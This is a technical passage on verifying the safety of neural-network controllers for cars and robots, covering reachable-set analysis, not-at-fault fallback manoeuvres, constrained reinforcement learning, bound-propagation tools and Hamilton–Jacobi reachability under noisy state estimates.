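Lin and colleagues combine the formula for a proposed manoeuvre with those for the traffic rules, then compute which states the car could reach while satisfying all of them and avoiding the forbidden states. Unlike the reachable set of a fixed policy, this set allows for any choice of controls. The computed set is an over-approximation, so if it becomes empty within the horizon, no compliant trajectory exists and they reject the manoeuvre. If it stays non-empty, a planner must still find an actual trajectory in it to prove that a compliant one exists.

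According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), some rules, such as right of way and merging in turn, are hard to formalise because they depend on what other drivers will do. The paper also describes work in signal temporal logic, which measures how well a run satisfies a rule. For example, if a rule requires a gap of 40.4 m, a gap of 42 m satisfies it with a margin of 1.6 m.

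Rules can also conflict. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page states that a car must swerve across a lane marking to avoid a sudden obstacle if doing so would not cause another crash. A verifier that treated both the marking and the obstacle as hard constraints would find no permitted action, so the rules need to be ranked by priority.

### Why nobody can guarantee "no collision ever"

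A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars close on every side, cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. Even there, another driver could hit it. If the set $W$ of possible disturbances includes everything other drivers can physically do, the backward reachable tube covers nearly every state that occurs in traffic.

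*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) discusses inevitable collision states, from which every trajectory ends in a crash. In its experiments with a model car, a much longer look-ahead time eliminated the collisions. Looking further ahead keeps a car out of some of these states, but another driver can still force it into one.

A verifier can restrict $W$ to reasonable behaviour, as RSS does with its braking limit. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) similarly suggests assuming that others drive at no more than, say, 110% of the speed limit. The proof then doesn't cover a driver who goes faster.

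### Fault and fallback manoeuvres

The other remedy is to change what must be proved. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik et al., 2019) defines a moving robot as not at fault if it intersects no obstacle, and a stationary robot as never at fault. *REFINE* (2022) applies the same idea to cars, and *RADIUS* (2023) weakens the requirement by only limiting the probability that a moving car hits something.

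To prove this property, Vaskov and colleagues make every planned trajectory end with the car braking to a stop. The car follows the first part while it computes the next plan. If it finds a new plan whose final stop is also collision-free, it switches to that plan. Otherwise, it brakes as the old plan specifies. Orzechowski and colleagues give the inductive argument for this scheme. If the car starts with a verified fallback and only adopts plans that include another verified fallback, it always has one. The first part of the plan can come from a neural network without weakening the proof, because a separate program checks the fallback.

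This scheme also makes the analysis less cautious. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) notes that a city driving system typically plans ten seconds or more ahead but executes only about the first tenth of a second before it replans. Requiring one trajectory to avoid everything that other road users might do in ten seconds can stop the car from overtaking a slow vehicle in the next lane. The car only needs to be able to respond safely to each thing they might do.

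Vaskov and colleagues' method caused no at-fault collisions in thousands of simulations, and they demonstrated it on a Segway and a small electric vehicle. Their guarantee assumes that the predictions contain every obstacle within sensor range at every moment, and they leave sensing and prediction to others. Under partial observability, that assumption is often the hardest part to justify.

Whether a collision counts as a failure also depends on the convention used to assign fault. Under RSS, a car with a green light is not responsible if a pedestrian steps out too close for it to stop. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving policies, classifies every contact with a vulnerable road user as the car's fault.

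### Cars that stopped in live lanes

The induction also requires that the car can safely stay wherever the fallback ends. Two fatal crashes in the United States call this into question when the fallback is to stop in the lane. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that a Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida on the evening of 6 October 2025 when a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck rear-ended another Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died.

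Tesla's reports to the regulator list the driver-assistance system in both cars as "verified engaged". They withhold the crash narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matches the Florida crash to one of these reports by time, place, model and outcome. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the driver may have had a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* adds that the drivers may have fallen asleep. The public evidence does not show why either car stopped or that the software caused either death.

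The crashes are still a counterexample to the definition. Under the rule of Vaskov and colleagues, neither car was at fault from the moment it stopped, whatever the reason it stopped, and a stationary car is likewise never at fault in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. The speed limit on the Florida road was 65 mph, or about 29 m/s. A driver who takes 1.5 s to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 149 m to stop from that speed. If that driver is any closer when they recognise that the car ahead is stationary, they will hit it unless they can steer around it.

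The definition of safety matters especially for a policy with imperfect observations, because a false detection can trigger an emergency stop. If stopping always counts as safe, such a stop can never count as a safety failure, no matter how many cars are following.

Vaskov and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter definition could require the car to leave others room to brake or swerve, but this needs assumptions about how quickly others react. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) admits that stopping may be unsafe and mentions another option, a final position inside an invariant set, which is a set that the system can stay in indefinitely. On a motorway, a fallback could end on the hard shoulder, with

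$$X_{\text{end}} = \{\, x : v = 0 \text{ and } \mathrm{occ}(x) \subseteq D_{\text{stop}} \,\},$$

where $D_{\text{stop}}$ leaves out the live lanes. Reaching the shoulder takes longer than braking and may require crossing a lane that the car cannot fully see. From some states no such fallback will exist, and braking in the lane may then be the least dangerous option left, but the verifier should not record it as safe.

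### Penalties and constraints that can be proved

Many systems use simpler measures of danger than these sets. Time-to-collision divides the gap by the speed at which it is closing. If two cars both travel at 20 m/s, 10 m apart, the gap isn't closing and the time-to-collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car behaves as in the RSS worst case, they collide after about 1.7 s, at a relative speed of nearly 10 m/s. A penalty for a short time-to-collision would not have discouraged the policy from driving this close. Lin and colleagues include time-to-collision in the description they give the language model, but base the safety check on reachable sets.

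A planner can also weigh the risk of each action. Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2019), in *Risk Assessment and Planning with Bidirectional Reachability for Autonomous Driving*, sample possible movements of the car and of other vehicles and favour actions that stay clear of unseen traffic. Because the safest action is often to stop and stay stopped, they add a second weight that favours progress. On models of 73 real intersections, the method cut the median collision rate by a factor of 7.5 compared with an earlier planner. The improvement is statistical, and the method doesn't rule out collisions.

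In reinforcement learning, the usual step beyond a fixed penalty is a limit on expected cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, $d = 0.001$ permits an average of one collision per thousand runs even when training succeeds. Setting $d = 0$ makes zero collisions the goal but doesn't prove that the trained network meets it, because training estimates the expected cost from a limited number of runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) concludes that such methods give no hard guarantee during or after training, and suit only tasks where unsafe actions do little damage.

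They contrast this with three ways of enforcing a constraint on every action: masking unsafe actions, as the shields for small finite models do, replacing the proposed action with some safe action, and projecting it onto the closest safe action. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1.5 m/s² and any acceleration up to 0.4 m/s² is safe, projection applies 0.4 m/s², while replacement might apply full braking. Their method uses reachability analysis to determine which actions are safe. If the measurement error is bounded, an action must be safe in every state consistent with the measurement. The guarantee depends on that bound and on the predicted movements of other road users.

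Penalties remain useful alongside such a constraint. A policy trained to keep its distance will need fewer corrections, and a penalty can rank outcomes that are all unsafe. If another driver cuts in so closely that no safe action is left, collisions at 2 m/s and 15 m/s both violate the constraint, but a penalty that grows with impact speed ranks the slower one as less bad.

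## Forward reachable sets under noisy observations

Gaps, speeds and lane positions are continuous, so a verifier for driving cannot list states one by one as it could in a grid world. Instead it passes a whole set of states through the closed loop, one step at a time:

1. Start with a set $X_t$ that contains every state the system can be in at time $t$.
2. Find all observations that these states can produce, given a limit on the sensor error.
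3. Find all actions that the network can choose for those observations.
4. Find all states that can follow. These form $X_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats.

For linear dynamics, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write the loop as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c + \omega_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + \nu_t, \qquad u_t = \pi(y_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a network without memory. The disturbance $\omega_t$ and the measurement error $\nu_t$ have known limits but unknown distributions, so the result is a verdict for the worst case and contains no probabilities.

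In practice, methods over-approximate each of these sets. In forward analysis, an over-approximation can be used to prove both that the system avoids a failure set and that it ends in a goal set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) contrasts this with backward analysis, where proving that the system reaches the goal requires an under-approximation of the set of starting states.

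### A robot beside a wall

Suppose that a robot should follow a line on the floor, and that a wall runs parallel to the line, 1.3 m to its left. Let $x$ be the robot's distance to the left of the line in metres. The policy steers back in proportion to the measured distance, which may be wrong by up to 0.1 m:

$$x^+ = x + 0.1u, \qquad u = -(x + e), \qquad x \in [1, 1.2], \qquad e \in [-0.1, 0.1].$$

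The simplest analysis computes a separate interval for each quantity. The measured distance lies between 0.9 and 1.3, so the action lies between −1.3 and −0.9. Adding a tenth of the lowest action to the lowest position, and a tenth of the highest action to the highest position, gives $[0.87, 1.11]$ for the next position.

Neither end of this range can occur. To reach 0.87, the robot would have to be at 1 m and apply the action for a measurement of 1.3 m, but at 1 m it measures at most 1.1 m. Substituting the policy into the dynamics accounts for the action's dependence on the position and gives $x^+ = 0.9x - 0.1e$, which has the exact range $[0.89, 1.09]$.

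The difference is 2 cm on each side, but it compounds. If the current range has width $w$, separate intervals give a next range of width

$$w + 0.1(w + 0.2) = 1.1w + 0.02,$$

which grows without limit. The exact width is $0.9w + 0.02$, which stays at 0.2 if it starts there.

| Step | Exact range (m) | Separate intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.89 to 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.11 |
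| 10 | 0.28 to 0.48 | −0.04 to 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.03 to 0.23 | −1.11 to 1.38 |

At step 20 the computed range extends past the wall, so the analysis can't certify the policy. The real robot never moves left of its starting position and is by then within 24 cm of the line. The policy is safe, and the analysis fails only because it doesn't track how the action depends on the position.

### What each representation keeps

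Most newer methods try to preserve some of this dependence. Linear relaxation, of which CROWN is the best-known version, encloses the network between two linear functions of its input. The only difficult parts are the nonlinear units. For a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$ whose input lies between $l < 0$ and $r > 0$, the tightest linear upper bound is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{r(z-l)}{r-l},$$

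and any line $az$ with $0 \le a \le 1$ is a valid lower bound. On $[-1, 1]$ the upper bound is 0.5 too high at $z = 0$. On $[-0.5, 0.5]$ the error there is only 0.25, so narrower input ranges give tighter bounds.

Everett and colleagues use these linear bounds in place of the range of actions. To find the largest possible value of a state variable at the next step, they take the upper bound of each action that increases the variable and the lower bound of each action that decreases it. They then maximise this linear expression over all current states and errors. In the robot example the policy is linear, so the expression is $0.9x - 0.1e$ and the range is exact. They note that some earlier methods applied both extreme actions at every state, which is far too cautious because a real policy would hardly ever do so.

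A zonotope stores a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Let $x = 1.1 + 0.1\alpha$ and $e = 0.1\beta$. Then $u = -1.1 - 0.1\alpha - 0.1\beta$, and

$$x^+ = 0.99 + 0.09\alpha - 0.01\beta,$$

which again gives $[0.89, 1.09]$. The same $\alpha$ appears in the position and in the action, so the two partly cancel. A star set is similar but can also impose linear constraints on the coefficients, which allows it to describe less regular shapes.

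This benefit disappears if one program analyses the network and passes only the range of actions to another that analyses the dynamics. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) criticise an existing tool for this in *POLAR*. The tool uses star sets for the network and zonotopes for the dynamics, but cannot track how the action depends on the state from one step to the next. The handover between the programs causes this weakness, since the zonotope above captured the same dependence.

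POLAR uses Taylor models, each consisting of a polynomial $p(x_0)$ in the starting state and a remainder interval $I$ that bounds the approximation error. It passes these through the network layer by layer. Taylor series require a smooth function, so at the kink of a ReLU, POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials, which require only continuity. For a ReLU on $[-1, 1]$, a Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 leaves a remainder of ±0.25, and one of degree 2 leaves ±0.125.

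Measurement errors are harder for this method because a new one arrives at every step, so the starting state alone no longer determines later states. One option is to put the errors in the remainder. In the robot example, $x_t$ then equals $0.9^t x_0$ plus a remainder between $-r_t$ and $r_t$. Handling the remainder with plain interval arithmetic gives $r_{t+1} = 1.1r_t + 0.01$, which grows without limit, like the separate intervals. Recording how each step transforms the remainder instead gives $r_{t+1} = 0.9r_t + 0.01$, which never exceeds 0.1. Huang and colleagues keep such a record for the linear operations inside the network, an idea they adapted from methods for differential equations.

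The wrapping effect is the overestimate that builds up when an analysis encloses a set in a box after every operation. Suppose each step turns a square by 45° and the analysis then encloses the result in the smallest upright box. Each box has sides 1.41 times as long as the one before. After eight steps the real square is back where it began, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long as the square's.

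| Representation | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Range of each variable | All relations between variables |
| Linear relaxation | Linear bounds on the action as a function of the observation | The network's exact shape between the bounds |
| Zonotopes, star sets | Linear relations between variables | Curved relations, and the link to the state if only a range is passed on |
| Taylor models | Polynomial dependence on the starting state | Relations inside the remainder |

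None of these is best for every purpose. Marzari and colleagues compared tools that check single decisions and found that methods based on bound propagation scaled better with the number of checks than exact solvers did. They found no standard benchmark for whole runs.

### Splitting and joint bounds

Splitting the set of states is the usual remedy for loose bounds. In the robot example with separate intervals, each halving of the pieces halves the excess width. Cutting $[1, 1.2]$ in half changes the next range from $[0.87, 1.11]$ to $[0.88, 1.10]$, and cutting it into quarters gives $[0.885, 1.095]$.

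When observations are noisy, splitting only the starting set does not stop the computed range from growing over many steps. Even if the robot's starting position is known exactly, using separate intervals for position and action gives a range of width $0.2(1.1^t - 1)$ after $t$ steps, because each step adds a new error and magnifies the earlier ones. Splitting the starting set into arbitrarily small pieces only delays the computed range from reaching the wall until step 28 instead of step 20. To prevent this, the analysis has to split again at later steps or track how the action depends on the position.

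Everett and colleagues combine splitting with linear relaxation, which is fast enough to analyse many pieces. They report that their method overestimates the reachable set by a fifth as much as an earlier method based on more computationally demanding optimisation, and takes 1/150 of the time. They also applied it to a quadrotor model with noise and to a system with 270 state variables. But splitting the range of each of just six variables into ten intervals produces a million pieces.

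Joint multi-step bounds avoid storing a simplified set after every step. The analysis treats several copies of the policy and the dynamics as one long function of the starting state and all the errors. For two steps of the robot example this function is

$$x_2 = 0.81x_0 - 0.09e_0 - 0.1e_1,$$

with the range $[0.791, 0.991]$. Here two exact single steps would give the same answer. The advantage appears with several variables, since a box stored between steps cannot record, for example, that the cars furthest ahead are also the fastest. The price is a larger computation at each additional step, as with the unrolled recurrent networks described earlier. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists the accumulation of approximation error over many steps as an open question.

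### When faster control makes the proof harder

A controller that reacts more often usually performs better, but it can be harder to verify. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay on the runway. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image, and a fixed formula converts the estimates into a steering angle. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell in one step, and then identified the cells from which it is certain to stay on the runway.

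With one control decision per second, they could verify 90% of the cells. The share fell to 89% at two decisions per second, 76% at ten, and zero at a hundred. They attribute the decline to approximation error that accumulates with every step. The width of the cells helps explain why the decline is so severe. If 128 cells cover a width of 20 m, each is about 16 cm wide. An aircraft with a heading error of 10° drifts less than 1 cm sideways in a hundredth of a second, but if it crosses into the next cell, the analysis must allow for it being anywhere in that cell. At a hundred decisions per second, the computed position can therefore move sideways by up to 16 m in one second, while the aircraft drifts less than 1 m.

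ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided this by treating the control as continuous and replacing the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error margin. They verified 84% of the cells this way. But in about 80% of the cells, the available tools could not determine whether the margin was wide enough, and in a few others the tools found counterexamples that exceeded it by about 5%. Widening the margins by 10% reduced the verified share only to 83%, but those cells are proven safe only if the wider margins also hold where the tools could not check them.

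The camera in this study was a neural network trained to produce an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels from the aircraft's position and heading, with two further inputs that varied the appearance of the scene. The image network and the controller together form one network that takes the state directly as input, which makes the analysis possible. But the result covers only images that the image network can produce, and a shadow or a patch of rubber on the real runway may not look like any of them.

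### Controllers that act on camera images

The other way to obtain a set of images is to calculate it from the geometry of the scene. A bound on each pixel's error works badly here. If a camera turns by one degree, almost every pixel may change, some from black to white. A bound wide enough to include the turned image would also include almost any other picture.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) describe the set of images by the movements that produce it. They tested the method on three standard simulated tasks, including Acrobot, an arm with two links. Each link is a separate part of the image with its own mask. The first link's angle rotates its part, and both angles together rotate and shift the second link's part. For each pixel, the method computes linear upper and lower bounds as functions of these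 movements. It then blends the parts into one image, accounting for which part covers which, and uses CROWN to carry the bounds through the policy and the dynamics.

The six-layer policies were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and acted on colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The computed sets remained useful for several steps in all three tasks. At the highest resolution, bounding the images took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 seconds for Acrobot. Existing methods could not produce a guaranteed set for the cart and pole or Acrobot, even for one step.

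The bounds became looser at each step, most of all for the second link of the Acrobot. They were also looser for larger images, but each image size had its own policy, so the larger images may not be the cause. Estornell and colleagues measured looseness by comparing the bounds with the most extreme values from a set of simulated runs. Since the true extremes may lie beyond the simulated ones, this comparison can make the bounds seem looser than they are. Estornell and colleagues did not test whether any of the systems stayed out of a failure set.

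In these experiments, the uncertainty is in the state. The verifier does not know the exact arrangement of the scene, but the policy receives a perfect image of it from the camera. Estornell and colleagues considered only movements, though their definitions also allow for changes in brightness and contrast. The method needs a model of the dynamics and a scene that divides into known parts, so it is better suited to simulators than to real streets.

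### A navigation study that checks single decisions

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* combines a constraint during training with a POLAR analysis afterwards. A wheeled robot must reach a goal in a simulated 10 m by 10 m arena with eight obstacles. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within half a metre of an obstacle.

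The constraint limits the conditional value at risk of the total cost $C$ of a run,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{k}\left\{ k + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C - k, 0)]}{1-\alpha} \right\},$$

which is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ of runs. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.9$ and a limit of 10. If nine runs in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 20, the ordinary average is 2, well below 10, but the worst tenth of runs costs 20 and breaks the limit.

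After training, POLAR computes the range of speeds and turning rates that the policy can output when each input is wrong by up to 0.01. The study combines the lowest, middle and highest speeds and turning rates into nine pairs, and simulates the robot's motion under each pair until the next decision. A state passes if none of the nine simulations results in a collision.

This procedure checks single decisions rather than whole runs, and only the range of actions has a formal guarantee. The collision check samples nine actions from that range and looks one decision ahead, and the study states that it does not prove the closed loop safe. The error of 0.01 matches noise used in training and is not based on measurements of the robot's laser scanner.

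| Method | Runs with a collision | Average cost | States that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no constraint | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| RCPO, penalises average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| CVaR-CPO, an earlier method that limits the worst runs | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA, the study's method | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

The study argues that the pass rate detects risks that average cost misses, since VIA has a higher cost than RCPO but also a higher pass rate and fewer collisions. Other results weaken this argument. The unconstrained policy collides almost four times as often as RCPO but has a higher pass rate. When the VIA policy ran on a physical robot, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of runs, while the pass rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%. The reported computing times suggest that a run contains about 90 states, most of which are probably far from any obstacle. A state can also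 pass even when a collision two decisions later is unavoidable, as with the car that brakes correctly but too late.

The VIA policy also takes a running budget for the remaining cost as input. This budget is a simple form of memory. Training updates it at every step, but verification holds it at its starting value, so the analysis may check inputs that differ from those in an actual run.

The study used networks with hidden layers of only 26 units to keep POLAR practical, but POLAR still took 2.5 seconds per state. A later section discusses how this time grows with network size.

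### Training policies that are easier to verify

Two policies that behave identically can differ in how easily a fast method can verify them. For example, a single linear layer can compute the policy $u = -y$, and linear relaxation is exact for it. A network can also compute this policy as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$. When $y$ ranges from −1 to 1, the relaxed bounds of the second version allow any action between −0.5 and 0.5 at $y = 0$, although the network outputs zero there.

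Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, use this freedom during training. After every update they compute the reachable boxes with CROWN and add a penalty for their total volume,

$$L_{\mathrm{vol}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \prod_i \left(\overline{x}_{t,i} - \underline{x}_{t,i}\right),$$

where $\overline{x}_{t,i}$ and $\underline{x}_{t,i}$ are the upper and lower bounds on state variable $i$ at step $t$. Other terms draw the boxes towards the goal and away from obstacles. The boxes depend smoothly enough on the network's weights for ordinary gradient-based training to reduce the penalty.

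In one experiment, two policies steered a simple wheeled vehicle, one trained with a weight of 4 on the volume term and the other with 0.05. Their simulated runs were almost identical, but the first policy's computed sets were much tighter. In another, a small network steered the vehicle past two obstacles to its goal in 24 steps, and its computed sets stayed clear of both. A linear policy also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its computed sets overlapped one of them, so the method could not certify it. The largest test was a quadrotor model with six state variables, which flew past two obstacles in 20 steps.

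Optimising against the verifier does not compromise safety here, because the bounds are sound for any network, however it was trained. The penalty can still make a policy sluggish, and it does not guarantee that training will produce a policy that passes verification.

A further penalty helps bring the sets to a stop. If the set at one step lies inside the set at the step before, the system can never leave the earlier set, and the guarantee has no time limit. In the wall example, the interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$ has this property, since $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1$. Once the robot is within 10 cm of the line, it stays there despite the measurement errors. Chaudhury and colleagues found such a set for their vehicle after 22 steps. It was about 5.5 units long and the goal region was 1 unit across, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays inside it.

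These policies read the exact state, and only the starting state was uncertain. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) considers controllers that act on an estimated state, and requires the computed sets to cover every true starting state within a fixed distance of the estimate. The estimator's error changes during the run, and the next section uses value functions to address this.

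### Certified safety under perturbed inputs

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, an analysis can follow individual sequences of actions instead of regions of space. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) does this for simulated motorway driving. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and another scores each action. An adversary may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ at every step. The analysis looks for a value of $\varepsilon$ for which no such changes can make the car unsafe within 5, 10 or 15 steps.

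At each step, the method bounds the estimated positions and then the scores. Suppose braking scores between 4 and 6, holding speed between 5 and 7, and accelerating between 1 and 3. Accelerating always scores less than holding speed, so the adversary can't make the policy accelerate, but may be able to make it brake. The method then simulates both remaining actions and repeats the analysis from each resulting state. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, the method certifies this $\varepsilon$ and tries a larger one.

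The states in this tree are exact, so they need no enclosing boxes, which could grow. The perturbation affects only which branches the policy can take. Five actions over 15 steps still allow about 30 billion sequences, but in the experiments the policy usually had few possible actions at each step. With 15 steps, the search visited fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible nodes.

Neither the original policies nor those with standard adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data, achieved a meaningful certificate. The best balance of reward and certified safety came from a hybrid that trained the complete policy for robustness and the position estimates to stay accurate under perturbation.

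Exact states require a known starting state, a deterministic simulator and, in the main scenario, other vehicles that drive at constant speed. Each certificate therefore covers one starting situation and one future for the surrounding traffic. In training, Wu and colleagues used perturbations of one to three brightness levels out of 255, far smaller than a change from day to dusk.

### A missed pedestrian is not a small error

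All of these methods need a limit on how far an observation can be from the truth. Such a limit suits a distance sensor that is wrong by up to 10 cm, but not a detector that fails to report a pedestrian. Suppose the detector gives the distance to the nearest pedestrian and returns 50 m if it finds nobody. If it misses a pedestrian 10 m ahead, the error is 40 m. A limit of 1 m excludes this case, so a proof based on that limit does not cover it.

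Raising the limit to 40 m includes the missed pedestrian but makes the observation almost useless. Even on an empty road, a reading of 50 m would be compatible with a pedestrian 10 m away. The analysis could then certify only policies that always drive slowly enough to stop within 10 m.

Including the camera image and the detector network in the analysis can help when the missed pedestrian is visible in the image. The error is then in the network's output rather than in the image, and the analysis can find it if its set of images includes one with her in that place and in those clothes. If she is behind a windowless van, she changes no pixels, and the analysis can account for her only if its set of starting states includes her.

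## Hamilton–Jacobi reachability with errors in the state estimate

Forward methods lose precision because they store every reachable set as a box, a zonotope or another simple shape. Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability works backwards from the failure set and stores a number for every point on a grid of states. The states where this number is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, which can have any shape.

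### The value function

The number begins as a distance. Let $l(x)$ be the signed distance from state $x$ to the failure set $F$, which is positive outside $F$, zero on its boundary and negative inside. For an aircraft that must stay within 10 m of a runway's centre line, $l = 10 - |p|$, where $p$ is its sideways position. The worst value along a run from time $t$ to the horizon $T$ is

$$J = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(x(\tau)).$$

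A run that enters $F$ even for an instant has $J \le 0$, however far from $F$ it ends.

$J$ depends on the controller's actions $u$ and on the disturbance $d$, such as wind. The value function is the best $J$ that the controller can secure when the disturbance does its worst:

$$V(x,t) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \min_{d(\cdot)} J.$$

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe this as replacing a game with a yes-or-no outcome (does the system hit the failure set?) by one with a score (how close does it come?). The disturbance may react to the controller's present action but can't foresee later ones. If $V > 0$, the controller can keep the system out of $F$ until $T$. If $V \le 0$, the disturbance can force it in, so the tube is

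$$\{\, x : V(x,t) \le 0 \,\}.$$

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this set exactly matches the unsafe states only under two conditions that earlier theorems often omitted. The failure set must include its boundary, and for each state and action, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. Without convexity, some states with a value of exactly zero are safe. A positive value still guarantees safety, so in collision avoidance the omission does not lead to false proofs of safety.

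### The variational inequality

Nobody can compute $V$ by trying every run, but it satisfies an equation that links each state's value to the values of neighbouring states a moment later. With dynamics $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$, this equation, called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality, is

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H,\; l - V \right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x),$$

$$H = \max_{u} \min_{d} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

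The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction of fastest increase in the value, and $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the system's motion changes the value. The Hamiltonian $H$ is this rate when both sides play optimally. $\partial V/\partial t$ is the rate at which a fixed state's value changes as the deadline approaches. If $H$ and $\partial V/\partial t$ sum to zero, the value stays constant along a run in which both sides play optimally.

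The term $l - V$ can't be negative, because the smallest distance to $F$ along a run can't exceed the present distance. The outer minimum requires at least one of the two terms to be zero in every state. If the closest approach is still to come, the first term is zero, and if it is happening now, $V = l$. Without $l - V$, the calculation would find only the states from which the system is in $F$ exactly at time $T$, and would miss runs that pass through $F$ and leave before $T$. The condition at time $T$ sets $V = l$, because no time is left, and the solver works backwards from there.

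For example, a drone is $y$ metres from a wall. It can fly away from the wall at up to 1 m/s, while the wind pushes it towards the wall at up to 1.5 m/s. Then $H = 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and $V = y - 0.5(T-t)$, so with two seconds left the tube contains every position within 1 m of the wall. If the wind reaches only 0.5 m/s, $H$ is positive and the drone can always move away, so $V = y$.

### Why the standard game fails under partial observability

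The maximum over $u$ in the Hamiltonian lets the controller choose a separate action for each true state. Suppose the drone is flying at a fixed 1 m/s towards a board 1 m wide and 0.4 m ahead, and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. If it is 0.2 m to the left or right of the board's centre, it can swerve further to that side and clear the edge by 0.1 m. Both positions are therefore safe in the standard game.

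Suppose the estimator places the drone at the centre, with an error of up to 0.2 m. The drone could be in either position, and the two require opposite swerves. If it is on the left and swerves right, it hits the board 0.2 m to the right of the board's centre. No action is safe in both positions, although a controller given the drone's true position could keep it safe in either one.

Paudel and Borquez tested a safety filter that uses the standard tube and treats the state estimate as exact. In one simulation, a car moved at constant speed past an obstacle, and estimation error was the only source of failure. The filter reduced collisions only from 93.4% to 61.3% of 2,000 runs. In another simulation, a quadrotor using the filter in worst-case wind collided in 70.8% of runs.

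### Folding the sensor and policy into the dynamics

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid this difficulty by verifying a policy that is already fixed. Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, has no controller left to optimise, so there is no choice that could depend on the true state. The sensor turns the state into an observation $p(x)$, the estimator $q$ turns this into an estimate with error $e$, and the policy $\pi$ acts on the estimate. Substituting each into the next gives

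$$\dot x = h(x,d,e) = f\big(x,\, \pi(q(p(x),e)),\, d\big).$$

Only the disturbance $d$ and the error $e$ remain as inputs, and the analysis treats both as adversaries. The Hamiltonian loses its maximum:

$$H = \min_{d,\,e} \nabla V \cdot h(x,d,e).$$

The rest of the inequality stays the same. The resulting tube contains the starting states from which this policy can fail. Gupta and Hwang had already put a fixed neural policy into an HJ equation, treating the errors of a learned dynamics model as the adversary, but their policy received the exact state.

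Lin and colleagues then assume that the estimate is $\hat x = x + e$, where each component of $e$ is bounded. Suppose the drone's policy is to swerve towards the nearer edge according to the estimate, and the error can reach 0.3 m. When the drone is 0.2 m right of centre, the worst error puts the estimate 0.1 m left of centre. The drone swerves left and hits the board, so this position now belongs to the tube.

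The difficult step is the minimisation over $e$, because $\pi$ may be a neural network. If the policy has a simple formula or a short list of possible actions, a program can find the minimum exactly. Otherwise, a neural network verifier computes a box $U(x)$ that contains every action the policy might take in state $x$, and the analysis uses the lower bound

$$H \ge \min_{d,\; u \in U(x)} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

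A lower $H$ gives lower values and a larger tube, so the result is conservative but sound.

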